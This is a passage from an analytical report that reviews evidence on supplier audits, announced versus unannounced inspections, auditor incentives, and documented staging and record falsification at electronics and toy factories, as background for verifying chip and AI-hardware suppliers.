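A drug factory that exports to the United States is more like a chip supplier than a kitchen is, because it is far from the inspector, under another government, and full of technical records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally announced its foreign inspections in advance. FDA investigators might also rely on the inspected plant for translation, which gives the plant some control over interviews even when the visit is a surprise. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) reports that the agency had avoided surprise visits abroad because of unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for escorts in restricted economic zones.

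RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the House Appropriations Committee directed the FDA to restart a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and set up a similar one in China. GAO warned that the FDA had not settled the pilots' design, and advised it to decide beforehand what information it would need to judge whether unannounced inspections were worthwhile. According to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, the agency then planned a controlled statistical comparison of announced and unannounced inspections.

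The Indian pilot began in March 2022 and the Chinese one in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA expanded use of unannounced inspections outside of the USA* (2025) reports that, up to May 2024, 94 of the 114 inspections in India and 16 of the 28 in China were unannounced. Because these figures count only visits, they do not show whether unannounced inspections found more violations.

The small number of plants that had notice would also limit any comparison. If investigators found a serious problem in 30% of the 20 Indian plants with notice, they would have to find serious problems in about half of the other 94 before the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

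In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, complained of a "double standard" because foreign companies had received notice that American manufacturers did not get. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it doesn't show how much companies can hide when they have notice.

### How conduct changes once inspectors arrive

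An unannounced audit stops being a surprise once the auditors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, surveys them without notice. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether patients fared differently while the surveyors were present. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, the study used Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared those during each survey with those in the three weeks before and after it.

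Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during a survey week died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks, a difference of about one death in 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals the rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks, though the confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stay, so hospitals do not seem to have lowered the death rate by admitting fewer patients.

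The improvement does not seem to come from the things surveyors check. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses are more vigilant when they know someone is watching, Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*. Jena, also a physician, called the inspectors' arrival "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017).

The effect is small, but it concerns something that hospital staff already have good reason to care about. A factory manager can presumably change more in the same week. A VAP audit takes several days, so conduct on the last day may be better than usual even if the audit was unannounced. The Las Vegas result suggests that auditors should first check whatever can be changed fastest and leave slower things, such as plumbing, for later.

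### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The inspectors in these studies worked for public authorities or accreditation bodies, but a supplier often pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the supplier. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and boiler gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

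As safeguards, an auditor could lose certification for an inaccurate report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Evidently many auditors were not taking all the samples.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly selected plants were audited under the reformed system, and the other 240 stayed with the old one.

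Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings as back-checks. They came without warning, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

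Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported 7% of those plants over the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

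The table combines all the pollutants. The first two rows come from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The other two are calculated from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
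| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean reading | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, 44% of readings should have been over the limit. A clean report lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit only to 34%, so the regulator learned little from it. After the reform, the regulator could learn more from a clean report.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform, so better auditors do not explain the change.

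About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

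The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

The experiment also cannot show which part of the reform caused the improvement, because every plant under the reform got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the money. They tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

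Plants knew the audit dates in advance under both systems. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could have run its filters or turned down its boiler for the day. Even so, auditors under the reform reported most of the violations that the surprise back-checks revealed. Dishonest auditors were therefore a much bigger problem in Gujarat than announced dates. Cleaning up for a day may have been too expensive, or plants may not have learned to do it in two years because they had always had the cheaper option of a dishonest auditor.

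### More inspections without more consequences

In a second Gujarat trial, run alongside the first and published in 2018, the researchers tested whether more frequent inspections by the regulator would reduce pollution. According to Makofske's summary, plants whose inspections doubled noticed the extra scrutiny and received more citations, but their average emissions did not change.

The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. If extra inspections mostly turn up moderate violations, and those rarely lead to serious penalties, a plant can receive more citations without changing how it operates. A buyer that audits a supplier twice as often but never reduces its orders should expect a similar result.

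### What carries over to chip suppliers

None of these experiments took place in an electronics factory, a fab or a data centre, so they apply to chip suppliers only by analogy. The kitchen studies suggest asking whether the supplier can hide a violation within the notice period. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the buyer wants to verify | What the supplier could do before the visit | Time needed |
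|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Unlock fire exits, send underage workers home | Minutes to hours |
| Working conditions | Rewrite months of working-hour records | Days to weeks |
| Mineral origin | Rewrite the ledger of ore received | Days to weeks |
| Chip integrity | Choose which finished chips the auditor may test | Minutes |
| End use | Move servers into or out of a building | Hours to days |

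A restaurant with 84 minutes' warning could not repair its plumbing, but VAP audits can be scheduled months ahead, which gives a factory enough time for everything in the table. The Las Vegas figure of 31% more critical violations may therefore understate how many more violations a surprise visit to an electronics factory would find. It could also overstate the difference if changing routines or keeping a secret is harder in a large factory than in a kitchen.

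Chip integrity is the exception, because a supplier cannot change the circuits of a chip it has already delivered. Notice is a problem only when the supplier chooses the samples, since it cannot prepare chips that the buyer picks from its own stock.

The VAP's incentives for auditors fall somewhere between those of the two systems in Gujarat. A factory cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, though it may pay for the audit. The scheme has no routine rechecks like those in Gujarat, where a college returned ten days later to measure again, and it pays no bonus for accuracy. An audit that the factory commissions and manages itself is closer to Gujarat's old system.

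Back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats the first one's work, would be harder to use at a hardware supplier's factory than in Gujarat, where the colleges doing them could take a fresh sample of water. If both auditors read the same forged payroll, a bonus for matching the back-check would reward a false result. The second check has to use evidence that the supplier did not prepare, such as interviews with workers away from the site or a later unannounced count of the servers.

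## What large collections of audit records show

Auditing firms and buyers hold the results of tens of thousands of audits, many of them at electronics suppliers. Researchers with access to these records can compare audits by who carried them out, who paid and whether the factory had advance notice. However, they cannot assign these conditions at random, and they see only what the auditor reported.

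### Violations found and violations present

The number of violations in an audit report depends on how many exist and what share of them the auditor finds and reports. An auditor who reports 60% of one factory's 10 violations lists six, as does an auditor who reports 20% of another factory's 30. If either factory's next report lists three, that factory may have halved its violations or become better at hiding them.

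*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives an example of how large the gap can be. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing audits of the same factory. Conditions there should not depend on which auditor is available, so if one kind of auditor reports more violations than another, the difference probably comes from the auditing. Detecting violations that every auditor misses requires an independent measurement, such as the back-checks in Gujarat.

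### How auditors and payers affect the count

Short and colleagues used this method on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing firms conducted the audits between 2004 and 2009, most often in the garment, accessories, electronics and toy industries. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, in areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send its toughest auditors to the worst factories.

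| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays | Buyer pays | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | No returning auditor | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team | All-male team | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | Almost 0.5 more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken one more course | One course fewer | 0.14 more |
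| Unannounced | Announced | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

The training courses taught auditors skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Managers of auditing firms told the researchers that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labour when no children are on site that day. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors said in interviews that factory workers are mostly women and talk more openly to female auditors. This is a plausible explanation for the gender difference, but it cannot be confirmed from the records.

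Who pays for an audit matters much less in this database than in Gujarat. Audit reports listed 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, whereas auditors under Gujarat's old system left out about two thirds of violations. One likely reason is that the Gujarat plants also chose their auditors, while in this database the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay.

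By the model's estimates, these differences combined would lead an all-male team with a returning auditor, paid by the supplier, to report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. A buyer can fix all of these factors cheaply, but it would still not know how many violations the better team had missed.

Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, even though factories typically had several weeks' notice of an announced audit. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.15). The estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about half a violation, or 7% of the average. In the Las Vegas kitchens, by contrast, surprise visits found 31% more critical violations.

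This result has several possible explanations. Most factories may do little staging, or they may stage all the time. A factory that permanently keeps a second set of time records is as ready for a surprise visit as for an announced one. The average also combines faults that a manager can fix in minutes with faults that take months, and the kitchen results suggest that notice matters mainly for the quick ones. Factories sometimes turn away unannounced auditors, and the faults those audits would have found are not counted. The records do not show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that dropping the announcement would by itself greatly change what auditors find in factories.

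### Whether notice helps factories improve

Factories in the 2016 study had about 0.9 fewer reported violations at their second audit than at their first, and 2.8 fewer by their fourth. The same three researchers, Short, Toffel and Hugill, found in *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (2020) that suppliers improved more after announced audits, more after audits by highly trained auditors, and most after audits that were both. This is the main evidence that advance notice helps suppliers improve.

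The working-paper version, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), gives the size of the effect. It covers 8,677 pairs of consecutive audits at 4,940 suppliers, and 76% of the audits were announced. The measure of improvement is:

ln((violations in the later audit + 1) / (violations in the earlier audit + 1))

A negative number means fewer violations. Using a ratio makes a fall from 12 violations to 6 count about as much as a fall from 4 to 2. Adding 1 keeps audits with no violations in the sample.

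Violations fell by 22% on average, from 7.2 to 5.6. After adjustment for other differences, they fell by 23% when the earlier audit was announced and 19% when it was unannounced. The gap is about 0.3 violations per factory.

Hugill and colleagues interpret an announcement as a gesture of trust, to which the supplier responds by cooperating. Managers at brands and auditing firms told them that unannounced audits convey distrust and feel like policing. The results on training fit this account. Suppliers improved more after announced audits if the auditors had more training, but training made almost no difference after unannounced audits. Auditors can presumably teach more to a manager who has set aside the day for them than to one who wasn't expecting them.

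Hiding violations from the announced audit would make the effect harder to find. If a factory hides three of its ten violations from the first audit, its count starts at seven and has less room to fall.

Two other objections are harder to answer. First, buyers usually decided whether to announce an audit, and the suppliers they picked for surprise visits might have improved less anyway. The study adjusts for the previous number of violations, the industry and many other factors, but unlike the 2016 study it compares different factories with each other. Second, the study still measures outcomes by the number of violations reported. A factory that has been through an announced audit knows what auditors ask for and may have learned to prepare better for the next one, whether or not it is announced.

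The effect was also somewhat fragile. When Hugill and colleagues left out pairs of audits less than 48 days or more than 433 days apart, the effect shrank slightly and its p-value rose to 0.08.

In the published study, Short and colleagues found that announced audits led to greater improvement in occupational safety and health, but not in child labour. One would expect this if notice mainly helps suppliers that fall short through ignorance, since child labour is unlikely to result from a lack of training.

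The working paper describes a "stark" trade-off between detection and improvement, and cites the 2016 study as showing that announced audits find fewer violations. That overstates the 2016 result, which was not statistically significant. In this firm's records, announcing audits reduced detection slightly at most and led to slight improvement at most. That is a reasonable case for announcing audits of safety equipment, but for child labour there was no improvement to weigh against the risk of weaker detection. Neither study covers tampered chips or diverted servers.

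### Audits based on unreliable information

In *New academic research finds many audits are unreliable*, Cornell University researchers Judd and Kuruvilla (2020) put the average unreliability of 40,458 audits at about 45%. Their article is about clothing brands, and they found that factories in China and India were especially likely to give auditors inaccurate information.

This does not mean that 45% of factories passed an audit they should have failed. An auditor who sees that the time cards contradict the production log can report that the records are unreliable, but one who is fooled by a good forgery will think they are sound. A count of the false records that auditors noticed would therefore understate how many there were, and would be little help in estimating how often they fooled auditors.

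How the buyer treats unreliable records matters a great deal. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 factories break the rules on working hours, and that 450 of these, or 45% of all the factories, falsify their records. Compliant factories have no reason to falsify theirs, so none do. Auditors catch 80% of unhidden violations and never fail a compliant factory. All these figures are invented except the 45%.

| Situation | Factories that pass | Violators among them |
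|---|---|---|
| No factory falsifies its records | 520 | 23% |
| 450 falsify, and auditors believe them | 880 | 55% |
| 450 falsify, and auditors fail any factory with false records | 430 | 7% |

If auditors believe the false records, a pass is almost worthless, since the share of violators only falls from 60% to 55%. If they recognise the records as false and fail the supplier, a pass means more than it would if no suppliers falsified records, because the falsifiers have been caught. Real auditing falls between these two cases. A buyer should at least ask its auditors to state whether they could verify the records, and should never count "could not verify" as a pass.

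### Hewlett-Packard's suppliers

The evidence closest to AI hardware comes from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). In *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015) studied 484 audits of 261 HP supplier plants in 14 countries between 2005 and January 2009. HP staff carried out about 91% of the audits, using the code of the electronics industry body that later became the Responsible Business Alliance.

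Auditors found that only 29% of the plants complied with the rules on working hours, 30% with those on emergency preparedness and 32% with those on hazardous substances. Distelhorst and colleagues take the high failure rates as some reassurance that suppliers were not deceiving the auditors. The rates do show that auditors were not deceived about everything, but they don't prove that the auditors found every problem or its full extent. A plant that admits to 70-hour weeks may be concealing 80-hour ones.

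At plants with more than one audit, compliance changed as follows between the first audit and the latest.

| Subject | First audit | Latest audit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted substances in products | 50% | 84% |
| Dormitories and canteens | 37% | 61% |
| Ergonomics | 27% | 46% |
| Working hours | 22% | 30% |
| Wages and benefits | 57% | 57% |

The improvement in working hours was small enough to be due to chance, and wages did not improve. There was no comparison group of unaudited plants, so even the larger gains may have had causes other than the audits. The pattern still makes sense, because a plant can repair a canteen once, but shorter weeks and higher pay cost it money every month.

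Better detection would not have helped much with overtime, because the auditors were already finding it. *Looking in the Wrong Places?*, a related study of HP's audits and of plants in South East Asia, traces the persistent overtime to the policies of global buyers and their lead suppliers. A buyer whose own ordering causes excessive hours could work that out from its order book without an audit.

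A plant's location mattered more to its labour standards than HP's audits or training. Plants in other developing countries scored 26 to 30 percentage points higher than plants in China, even after adjustment for differences between the plants. Plants with more audits did no better, and neither did those whose managers had attended 40 days of training. Distelhorst and colleagues attribute the gap largely to freer unions and campaign groups, which can expose abuses and press for changes between audits. *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, by Judd and Kuruvilla in The Conversation, cites similar evidence from a Cornell analysis, in which compliance rose significantly where workers could bargain with managers.

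The HP researchers also visited 45 plants to check the audits and found only a few discrepancies, including disciplinary wage deductions that continued at a Czech plant. The plants presumably knew the researchers were coming, so the visits were better at detecting careless auditing than staged compliance. At 29 plants audited by both HP's staff and outside firms, HP's staff put labour compliance at 56% and the outside firms put it at 51%. The similar scores are good evidence that HP was not inflating its suppliers' results, but both sets of auditors could have missed the same things.

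Using its own staff may have helped. In a later article for managers, Short and Toffel cite preliminary evidence that audits are more accurate when the buyer's employees do at least some of the inspections in a market, because the buyer can then judge the outside auditors' work.

### Recent scores from AMD and Foxconn

AMD designs processors, including AI chips, and requires its manufacturing suppliers to score at least 160 out of 200 in a VAP audit. AMD reports 81 VAP audits at its suppliers' factories in 2025. Of these, 63 were initial audits and 18 were closure audits, in which auditors return to check whether the factory has fixed the problems found earlier. The Alliance recognized 74% of the factories. Half of those got silver, 17% gold and 33% platinum, so about a quarter of all the factories reached platinum, the top level.

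AMD's figures for the previous year looked better on most measures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audits | 44 | 63 |
| Findings per initial audit | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Factories with recognition | 90% | 74% |
| AMD suppliers' lead over the Alliance's average score | 18% | 13% |
| Average rise in score from initial to closure audit | 7% | 42% |

Conditions may have worsened, but AMD may also have audited weaker factories than the year before, or auditors may have become stricter, which would be good news. A buyer cannot tell from the totals which of these happened.

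The 2025 findings included 12 priority findings, four on emergency preparedness and three on forced labour. Working hours accounted for 28 findings, so at least 35 of the 63 factories (56%) had no findings on working hours. That is far better than in the 2000s, when 29% of HP's suppliers complied with working-hours rules. The factories are different and the rules have changed, but some of the improvement could well be real, and some could also be due to better paperwork.

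Comparing countries is also difficult. AMD's suppliers had 63 findings from eight initial audits in Malaysia, about eight per audit, and 110 findings from 33 initial audits in Greater China, about three per audit. If the reports recorded every violation, the Malaysian factories had more than twice as many on average. But HP's data showed China lagging behind other developing countries, and Judd and Kuruvilla single out China for inaccurate information, so it is also possible that auditors in Malaysia found a larger share of the violations present.

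Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer of electronics, also assembles AI servers. I-Connect007's *Foxconn Completes Independent Audits At 9 More Manufacturing Sites* (2025), a company press release, reports that nine campuses in China, Vietnam, Malaysia, India and Mexico had an overall compliance rate of 89% in 2024. Auditors made one priority finding, about overtime at an outside service provider. Foxconn says the 2024 audits focused on campuses that needed stronger outside checks, so its other sites may do better. By the end of 2024, 45 of the 58 VAP-audited sites had earned recognition, eight at platinum level.

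The nine audits took 96 auditor-days and included interviews with 1,067 of 210,000 employees, about one in 200, or roughly 119 per campus. If 5% of the workers at a campus had paid illegal recruitment fees, a random sample of 119 would almost certainly include some of them. But if only one in ten of those workers would admit it to an auditor, there would be a 55% chance that no interviewee would report paying a fee. Making it safer for workers to talk would help more than interviewing more of them.

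### What a high score can mean

A high VAP score means that outside auditors spent several days on site, checked the factory against a long list of requirements and ended with few open findings. A factory needs competent managers and orderly records to score well, and one with blocked exits and no payroll would not. The score is useful to a buyer choosing between two unknown suppliers.

Suppliers can raise their scores through a closure audit, so the final score does not show how the factory looked when the auditors first arrived. AMD says that several suppliers chose to have a closure audit they did not need and raised their scores, in some cases from silver to platinum. Scores rose by an average of 42% in 2025. Because no score can exceed 200, some suppliers must have started at 141 or below, well short of AMD's minimum. A score is also weak evidence about anything the factory had the means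 and the motive to hide.

The Alliance defends the programme on the grounds that it gets problems corrected. According to Foxconn's release, the Alliance says that customers, investors and governments regard the "verified closure of audit findings" as critical to demonstrating compliance. This is a fair defence, and better than claiming that a score proves good conduct, because a problem that auditors found and other auditors later confirmed as fixed is a real result. HP's suppliers made their clearest gains on problems that an auditor can go back and look at.

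The defence is weaker when the auditor has to rely on the factory's records. A returning auditor can check an emergency exit by opening the door, but checking working hours mostly means reading time records again, after the factory has had at least three months to learn which entries would pass.

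## How electronics factories have staged and coached for labour audits

Audit reports are a poor guide to staging because they don't record deception that the auditors missed. Better evidence comes from workers who talked to researchers away from the site and undercover investigators who took jobs on the line, since both saw the factory when no auditors were there. They describe factories altering records, coaching workers (telling them what to say or show in an audit) and moving people out of sight. Auditors also describe pressure to soften their reports.

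### Behind the audits of nine toy suppliers

The most useful study of this kind is about toy suppliers. For *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct* (2007), Egels-Zandén asked three large Swedish toy retailers which of their Chinese suppliers complied best with their codes of conduct. He chose three from each retailer's list, nine in all. He reasoned that if even these suppliers broke the rules, worse ones probably did too.

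In early 2004, two former factory workers from a Hong Kong labour group approached employees outside the nine factories at lunch and dinner time, without telling the managers. About half agreed to talk. The two interviewed 108 employees, 10 to 15 per supplier, for about 20 minutes each. Egels-Zandén counted a supplier as breaking a rule only if at least two workers reported it and no colleague contradicted them.

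All nine suppliers in Egels-Zandén's study exceeded the monthly overtime limit, and five paid some workers less than the minimum wage. Eight complied with the rule on child labour. The best supplier broke two of the study's nine rules. One with an SA8000 certificate met fewer than half of the rules, and another broke eight even though the toy maker Mattel monitored it several times a year. The retailers seemed surprised and appalled, and told Egels-Zandén that several of these suppliers had passed their checks.

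The interviewers also asked what happened when auditors came. Workers at seven of the nine suppliers described some form of deception.

| Method | Suppliers using it |
|---|---|
| Telling workers what to say | 7 |
| Hiding part of the workforce | 4 |
| Paying workers for "correct" answers | 3 |
| Forging pay lists | 3 |
| Forging time cards | 3 |
| Forging employment contracts | 1 |

Some suppliers had workers sign two sets of pay lists and time cards, one for inspectors. Workers also described trips to the local cinema during audits, and having to pack away their belongings so that the workforce would look smaller.

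These counts probably understate forgery, because a payroll clerk can forge a pay list without production-line workers knowing, whereas every coached worker knows about the coaching.

Unannounced visits were evidently not enough to prevent this. Top Toy, one of the retailers, included them in its monitoring and bought from six of the nine suppliers.

The study's interviews are more than twenty years old and were open to bias. The interviewers belonged to a campaign group, and two Swedish groups had commissioned the inquiry, according to SwedWatch and Fair Trade Center's *Easy to manage*. Egels-Zandén tried to limit the bias by using a fixed guide of short factual questions. He also found that deception was only part of the explanation, because purchasing managers sometimes ignored reports of violations in favour of price or delivery time. His later paper, *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with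 MNC Codes of Conduct* (2014), followed toy suppliers over time and reached a more hopeful conclusion, as its subtitle, "Recoupling Policy and Practice", suggests.

### Pegatron's student workers

The clearest case of falsified records in electronics involves Pegatron, a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. Apple requires suppliers to get approval before employing student workers, and its code bars students from night shifts and overtime.

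China Labor Watch (2020), a labour group in New York, published its correspondence with Apple about Pegatron's plant in Kunshan. On 8 September 2020 the group wrote that students were working there and that their school would not let them leave. Apple replied two days later that it had dozens of its own employees at the plant, and had sent investigators after a video showed staff throwing workers' cards on the ground. It said the investigators had interviewed over 100 workers, reviewed documents and found no further incidents. Apple also said the group's other allegations were untrue, except on working hours.

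By November Apple had changed its account. Reuters' *Apple puts Taiwanese supplier Pegatron on probation over student workers* (2020) reports that Apple said Pegatron had misclassified students and falsified paperwork to disguise night work and overtime. Apple said the people responsible "went to extraordinary lengths to evade our oversight mechanisms". Apple stopped giving Pegatron new business until the supplier had corrected the problems. It said it had found no forced or underage labour, and that Pegatron had fired the executive who oversaw the student programme. Pegatron acknowledged that students in Shanghai and Kunshan had worked in breach of local rules, and said it had taken them off the production lines and compensated them.

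According to Apple's letter to the group, Apple made the discovery by accident when one of its employees at the plant noticed several workers holding a sign that congratulated a student on graduating. Pegatron had not applied to employ students, so Apple investigated.

China Labor Watch doubts this account. In October it had given Apple the phone number of a 17-year-old who said he had to work at the plant to get his graduation certificate, and a *Financial Times* reporter was already investigating. Apple says its employee saw the sign before the group's email arrived. The letters do not settle who deserves the credit, but they show that Apple's September check failed. By his own account, the student had been at the plant for at least three months when he resigned on 28 September, so he was there while Apple's investigators were interviewing his colleagues.

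Misclassifying student workers is an effective deception because it distorts both the factory's records and the sample of workers an auditor interviews. An auditor who asks for a list of student workers gets an empty one, and an auditor who picks names from the full list has no reason to ask those people about school. A student who is interviewed may keep quiet to protect their diploma. The deception depended little on advance notice, since Apple had staff on site every day.

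Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, 23 suppliers and brand representatives, and 46 garment workers. Several of the auditors described consultancies that sell factories false records and audit rehearsals. One said these consultancies were especially widespread in China and also common in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia. Another said suppliers in Pakistan hired consultants to set up double books for retirement benefits and insurance. Most of this evidence concerns the clothing industry, and the auditors spoke under pseudonyms.

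### Coached interviews

Coaching works best where workers' testimony is almost the only evidence. A factory's payroll doesn't show what a migrant paid a recruitment broker at home. In an open letter, China Labor Watch and nine other signatories cite the example of Cal-Comp, an electronics manufacturer in Thailand. Workers from Myanmar had paid unlawful recruitment fees equal to 30 to 90 days' wages and, according to the letter, were coerced into lying to auditors about it. Electronics Watch and the Migrant Worker Rights Network brought the case to light in a report in 2020.

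Some garment workers told Human Rights Watch that managers had warned them they would lose their jobs if an audit went badly. This may well be true if the buyer responds to bad audits by leaving, so managers may not need to threaten workers to keep them quiet. One woman who was experiencing sexual harassment said that she and her colleagues did not want their courage to deprive other workers of their livelihoods.

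Experienced auditors have ways to detect coaching or get past it. An auditor in Myanmar and Thailand found that coached workers would deny working overtime, so he instead asked them whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. A former brand representative took identical answers from different workers as a sign of coaching, and thought only interviews away from the factory gave credible information. But in a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10% reported that their audits included such interviews.

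Figures from ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, suggest how much workers don't tell auditors. In its surveys in India, 28% of workers reported experiencing sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of its audits there detected inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment. Each audit covers a whole factory, so if audits caught these cases, the share of audits finding one should be higher than the share of workers affected. Shame and fear would cause some of this gap even without coaching, and ELEVATE says audits are not designed to capture such abuses.

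### Foxconn before the 2012 inspections

In February 2012 Apple brought in the Fair Labor Association (FLA), a monitoring body it had just joined, to inspect its largest suppliers. Apple's *Fair Labor Association Begins Inspections of Foxconn* (2012) announced the visits on the morning they began and named factories in Shenzhen and Chengdu.

Within days, a Hong Kong labour group called Students and Scholars Against Corporate Misbehaviour (SACOM) alleged that Foxconn had prepared for the inspection. AppleInsider's *Factory workers claim Foxconn hid underage employees before FLA inspection* reports that SACOM had heard this from two workers in Zhengzhou. They said 16- and 17-year-olds no longer got overtime and managers had moved some of them to other departments. A worker in Chengdu said she was suddenly getting three breaks a day instead of one. In a statement that GoodElectronics published,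 SACOM added that the teenagers had previously worked from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

The headline about hiding underage employees goes further than the evidence. Apple's code allowed 16- and 17-year-olds to work but limited their hours and tasks, so the allegation is that Foxconn concealed breaches of those limits. The allegation also rests on second-hand accounts from two people at the Zhengzhou campus, which the FLA did not inspect. Foxconn may have prepared that campus in case inspectors came, but nothing it did there could have deceived them in Shenzhen or Chengdu. The extra breaks in Chengdu are better evidence of staging, though only one worker reported them. Apple did not respond to AppleInsider's questions. The FLA's president, Auret van Heerden, had said that he expected Foxconn to put on a show.

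Even if the inspections were staged, the FLA's March report listed problems with working hours, safety, pay and the use of interns, as SACOM's *Sweatshops are good for Apple and Foxconn, but not for workers* (2012) acknowledges. SACOM returned that spring to interview over 170 workers outside Foxconn's plants in Zhengzhou and Shenzhen. About a tenth had heard of the FLA, some of them because managers had asked them to prepare for its inspections. Other workers refused to talk, saying they had been warned at orientation not to speak to journalists and researchers. In Zhengzhou, men with Foxconn work cards interrupted the research, and one took down an interviewee's name and card number.

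Foxconn dismissed the report as "alleged conversations" with 170 employees and contrasted them with an independent audit organisation's formal interviews with more than 35,000. It also objected that SACOM had done its research just as the programme of corrections was starting.

The second objection is fair, since SACOM could not have measured the results of corrections that had barely begun. The first is weaker. The Fair Labor Association's *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report* puts the whole employee survey at 277 work-days inside the factories. That is more than 120 employees per work-day, which is feasible for a questionnaire but not for individual interviews. Surveying 35,000 people reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias if many of them leave out the same problems because they fear their managers. SACOM's interviewees had less reason to fear being overheard,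 but they were few and not randomly chosen, and their interviewers already had a low opinion of Foxconn.

### Hidden sites and softened reports

Moving the work itself to a site that auditors never see is harder to expose. In the Quaker Pet Group case, an example from outside electronics, a supplier falsified order forms to name a certified factory. Interviews at the audited factory might not reveal this, because its workers may not know about the other site. Someone would have to compare the orders with what the factory could plausibly produce, or find the second site.

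A factory can also try to influence the auditor instead of staging its premises. The owner of an auditing firm in Asia told Human Rights Watch that suppliers ask in advance whether an auditor is strict or "flexible", and hint at 50 or 100 more audits if the auditor is flexible. In India, a factory making plastic goods offered an auditor about $1,210 for "consultancy" after he found numerous violations, but he refused.

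In other accounts the pressure came from the buyer. An auditor in Myanmar listed more than 20 findings at a factory that supplied a Japanese brand, but her supervisor cut them to nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found pregnancy testing at a factory in Thailand. A brand was paying for that audit too, but his lead auditor told him to put the finding in an email and leave it out of the report.

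None of these examples comes from an electronics audit. Suppliers have less influence over VAP auditors because the Alliance picks the audit firm, but the Alliance's members include both the buyers and many of the factories.

### Undercover at Foxconn in 2025

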